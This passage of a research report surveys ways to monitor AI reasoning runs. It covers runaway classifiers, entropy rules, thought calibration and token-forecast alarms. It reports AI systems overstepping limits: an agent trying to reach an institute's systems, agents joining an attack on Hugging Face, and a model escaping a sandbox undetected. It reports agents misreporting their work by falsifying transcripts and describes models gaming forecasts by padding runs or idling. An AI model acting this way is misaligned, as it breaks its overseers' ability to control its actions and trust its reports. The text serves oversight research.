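averaged over the model's layers. Suppose the shared words are "apples", "weigh" and "bag", with 50%, 30% and 20% of the attention to the prompt. If their shares in the response are 40%, 30% and 30%, the similarity is 0.9. If the model has become fixed on "bag" and the shares are 5%, 5% and 90%, it is 0.3.

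For a 14-billion-parameter model, the average similarity was 0.81 for direct answering and 0.71 for effective reflection, but 0.12 for excessive reflection and 0.39 for looping. In GLM-4.7-Flash, however, looping runs averaged 0.75, close to the normal values, and only the share of attention to the prompt identified them.

Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier that combines the trend in the prompt's share, a summary of the similarity so far and the logarithm of the number of tokens written. They trained it on partial runs labelled with the state that the whole run eventually reached, so it forecasts how a run will turn out rather than how long it will be.

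Zhang and colleagues produced most of their runaways with inputs built to make a model reason for as long as possible. Across five models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, the classifier identified a run's state correctly 89.8% of the time on average, ranging from 84% to 94%. But the training examples for each state came from a different set of questions, so the classifier may partly be recognizing the kind of question. Accuracy was 96% or more on two sets of unfamiliar geography and history questions, but only 48% to 68% on econometrics. Some of those errors may just confuse the two harmless states, which wouldn't set off an alarm.

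The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, but its accuracy figures at different thresholds imply a minimum. The classifier flags a run when the combined probability of excessive reflection and looping exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so accuracy rises only if more of the removed flags were false than true. For GLM-4.7-Flash, accuracy rose from 77.5% at a threshold of 0.5 to 87.3% at 0.9. At least 9.8% of all the model's test runs were therefore false alarms at 0.5, and the share among harmless runs must have been higher. The minimum is 6.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model and lower for the other three.

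At a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, the 10,000 runs in the earlier example would produce about 980 false alarms. The rate may be lower on everyday questions, because many of the false alarms probably came from inputs that were meant to cause a runaway but failed. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the classifier labeled all such runs of one type "excessive reflection". The sweets example is one of these runs, and Zhang and colleagues argue that flagging it was reasonable even though it ended normally.

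The classifier's main advantage over a length alarm is speed. When a question left out a fact the model needed, the combined probability passed 0.5 after 450 tokens on average, while repetition began at about token 4,447. Harmless runs averaged roughly 1,200 to 2,100 tokens, depending on the model, so the warning came well before the run was unusually long. In two other groups of runaways, the probability passed 0.5 after 75 and 997 tokens, and repetition began at 994 and 2,141. (In use, the software checks only when the text reaches 256 tokens, 512, 1,024 and so on, so it couldn't have acted at token 75.)

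Requiring more certainty before warning removes much of this lead. At a threshold of 0.9, the warning came after 1,599 tokens for the questions with a missing fact, which was still early. In the other two groups, it came after 1,911 and 2,461 tokens, when repetition had already begun. All these times come from runs that became runaways, so they don't show how often normal runs also pass the threshold.

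Zhang and colleagues deny that the classifier mainly measures length, pointing out that it flags runs while they are still of normal length. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and training a version without the token count would be a better test.

When the classifier raised an alarm, the software shifted the model's attention back towards its normal pattern. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this lowered the share of looping runs from 56% to 40% and reduced accuracy on normal questions by 0.8 percentage points. A much cruder rule, which stops the model from repeating any sequence of three tokens, removed all the loops but reduced accuracy by 8 points, because normal answers repeat phrases too. A repetition counter that only raised an alarm would leave normal answers unchanged.

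Spontaneous runaways were too rare for Zhang and colleagues to collect enough for a test. The detection rates therefore apply to runaways that researchers caused on purpose, in a test where runaways were far more common than in ordinary use.

### Rising uncertainty and settled answers

A model's uncertainty about its next token is easier to monitor than its attention. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, measure this uncertainty as entropy. In 45.9 million tokens of reasoning, the most predictable 60% contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. Much of the entropy came from words such as "Wait" and "But", where the model may change direction.

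Their index divides the average entropy of the last 512 tokens by the average for the whole run so far. If the whole run averages 0.20 and the last 512 tokens average 0.45, the index is 2.25. When the index exceeds 2, the software inserts the marker that closes the reasoning, and the model has to answer. The index compares the run with its own past, so it needs no forecast or records of other runs.

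Because the last 512 tokens are also part of the whole run, the index at token i can't exceed i/512, so the rule can't stop a run in its first 1,024 tokens. It will also tend to miss a run that wavers from the beginning, because the two averages stay about equal. A word-for-word loop should lower the index, since the model assigns very high probability to each next token. The rule is therefore better suited to catching excessive reflection than looping.

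Across eight models, the rule raised average accuracy by 1.8 to 7.9 points but saved only 1 to 8% of the tokens. It stopped runs more often on harder questions. Accuracy rose overall among the stopped runs, but the rule may still have cut short some that would have ended in a correct answer. Part of the gain may come from runs that would otherwise have hit the token limit without giving an answer.

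A third option is to check whether more reasoning is likely to change the answer. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear probe on the hidden states to estimate the chance that the model's current answer matches the one it would give with its full budget, and stops the reasoning when this estimate passes a threshold. In one example from the paper, the estimate rose to 0.72 when the model first reached the right answer, fell to 0.48 as it reconsidered, and reached 0.99 when it returned to the same answer with seven steps of reasoning remaining.

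The threshold comes with a statistical guarantee. Suppose an operator accepts a different final answer in at most 10% of runs and wants 95% confidence in that limit. The software tries each threshold on a set of finished traces, which numbered 450 in this study. A threshold passes if stopping there would have changed at most 34 answers, or 7.6%. If the true rate were 10% or more, a result that good would occur less than 5% of the time. The software starts with the strictest threshold, relaxes it step by step until one fails, and keeps the last one that passed. (The actual method scores the probe's probabilities instead of counting changed answers, but it works in much the same way.)

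The method used up to 60% fewer reasoning tokens without losing accuracy on questions like those used for calibration, and at most 20% fewer on other benchmarks. It mainly shortened long traces and attempts that would have failed anyway, which is what someone monitoring for runaway runs would want. It can do this because the probe predicts whether the answer will change, not whether it is right. Another probe, trained to predict whether the answer was right, was overconfident.

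The guarantee limits the harm from stopping too soon, but it doesn't ensure that the method will stop a runaway. It applies on average to new runs that resemble the calibration traces. If 20 runs in 10,000 are runaways, a set of 450 traces would contain about one.

### Unusually short runs

A run that ends far below its forecast range may also be worth checking. If a coding task with a range of 150,000 to 600,000 tokens ends after 20,000, the bug may have been easy, or the agent may have reproduced the original fix from memory, stopped without finishing, skipped the tests or changed them so that they pass.

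Flagging short runs as well as long ones roughly doubles the false alarms, because about 5% of normal runs fall below a calibrated 90% range, in addition to the 5% or so above it. But short runs are quicker to check because there is less to read. A short-run alarm can't go off until the run has ended, so it can't save tokens, but it can still hold back the result until someone has looked at it.

A short trace doesn't always mean little thinking, because models can work out part of an answer without writing the steps. AISI measured this by having models solve mathematics problems with no written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model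 lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) links this ability to some changes in model design and to better text prediction before a model learns to reason. If so, the ability will probably keep growing.

If a new model writes less because it does more of the work without writing it out, a forecaster trained on an older model's runs will flag many of the new model's normal runs as too short. The operator would need records of the new model's runs before the lower end of the forecast range was useful.

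### How little length shows about behaviour

A harmful action can take very few tokens. An agent might need 300 tokens to copy a password to an outside server, which is 0.01% of a run of three million. Repeated runs of the same task typically differ in length by far more than that, so no forecast of the total could reveal the theft. An agent could also misbehave throughout a run of normal length.

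Long runs are ambiguous because a model given an impossible task may keep trying honestly or start cheating. AISI describes a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. In an attempt to cheat, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. A security alert revealed this, not the length of the run. An alarm based on run length might have fired too, but it would also have fired on a model that kept trying honest solutions.

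METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a much larger case, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible by mistake. Within hours, they found a way to produce the required answers, but many kept working for days because they believed the scoring would also check how they had got them. An alarm on token use might have drawn attention to such runs, but someone would still have had to read them to find out what the agents were doing.

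A token count kept by the provider's own servers is harder for an agent to alter than a transcript. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run different commands. Even if a transcript is unreliable, the token count can show that the agent did a lot of work.

Monitors that check agents' actions can also fail, and a monitor that tracks only token counts has even less information. In another AISI test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the test runs, and this was a pre-release version with its safeguards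 off.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, it finds that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. A long trace may therefore be more likely to reveal something that a short one would hide, at least when someone has told the model to hide it. This gives overseers who read the reasoning another reason to check short runs too.

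Researchers could test directly whether forecast errors help to detect misbehaviour. They could give agents the same tasks with and without a hidden incentive to cheat, forecast the tokens for every run, and check whether the runs in which agents cheated missed their forecasts by more. *TokenCast* and *BAGEN* score their forecasts against cost and success, so their results can't show this. Researchers would have to compare runs of the same task, because otherwise an alarm based on forecast errors could look good just by flagging hard tasks.

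### When the model has a stake in the forecast

An alarm based on the model's own forecast becomes less reliable if the model gains from making that forecast look good. If the model is penalized only for exceeding its forecast, its safest policy is to predict 10 million tokens for every task, and the alarm would never fire.

Penalizing misses in both directions creates other problems. Suppose a model had the same reward as L1 (1 point for a right answer, minus 0.0003 per token of error), but with its own forecast as the target length, and it forecast 10,000 tokens. If it finishes after 6,000, it loses 1.2 points by stopping there, but it can avoid the penalty by adding 4,000 useless tokens. If it needs 14,000 tokens for a right answer, continuing earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 points, so it does better by stopping at 10,000 with a wrong answer, which earns 0.

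An upper limit u on a run's length can be scored with a penalty that rewards honest forecasts. The penalty is 0.95 for each token the run goes above u and 0.05 for each token it falls below. Raising u by one token lowers the penalty by 0.95 if the run is longer than u and raises it by 0.05 otherwise, so the expected penalty is lowest when 5% of runs go over. This works only if the forecaster can't influence the run. A model that controls both the forecast and the run can bring the penalty to zero by ending the run at exactly u tokens.

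Some evidence suggests that models would find shortcuts like these. In two attempts by Lin and colleagues to train a small model to forecast its budget, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. Some agents in *AgentTime* finished early and slept until the requested time was up. The agents in the Hugging Face attack researched ways to alter their own transcripts because they expected the scoring to use them. No model in these cases misreported a token forecast to avoid an alarm, but the cases make it unwise to assume that none would.

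The simplest precaution is to reward the agent only for the quality of its work, never for matching a forecast. The operator can also collect the forecast in a separate session, as *AgentTime* did. Using an outside forecaster is a stronger precaution because it gets no reward for being right. But the forecaster learns what is normal from the agent's past runs, so if the agent has always padded its work, the forecast ranges will include the padding and the alarm won't fire.
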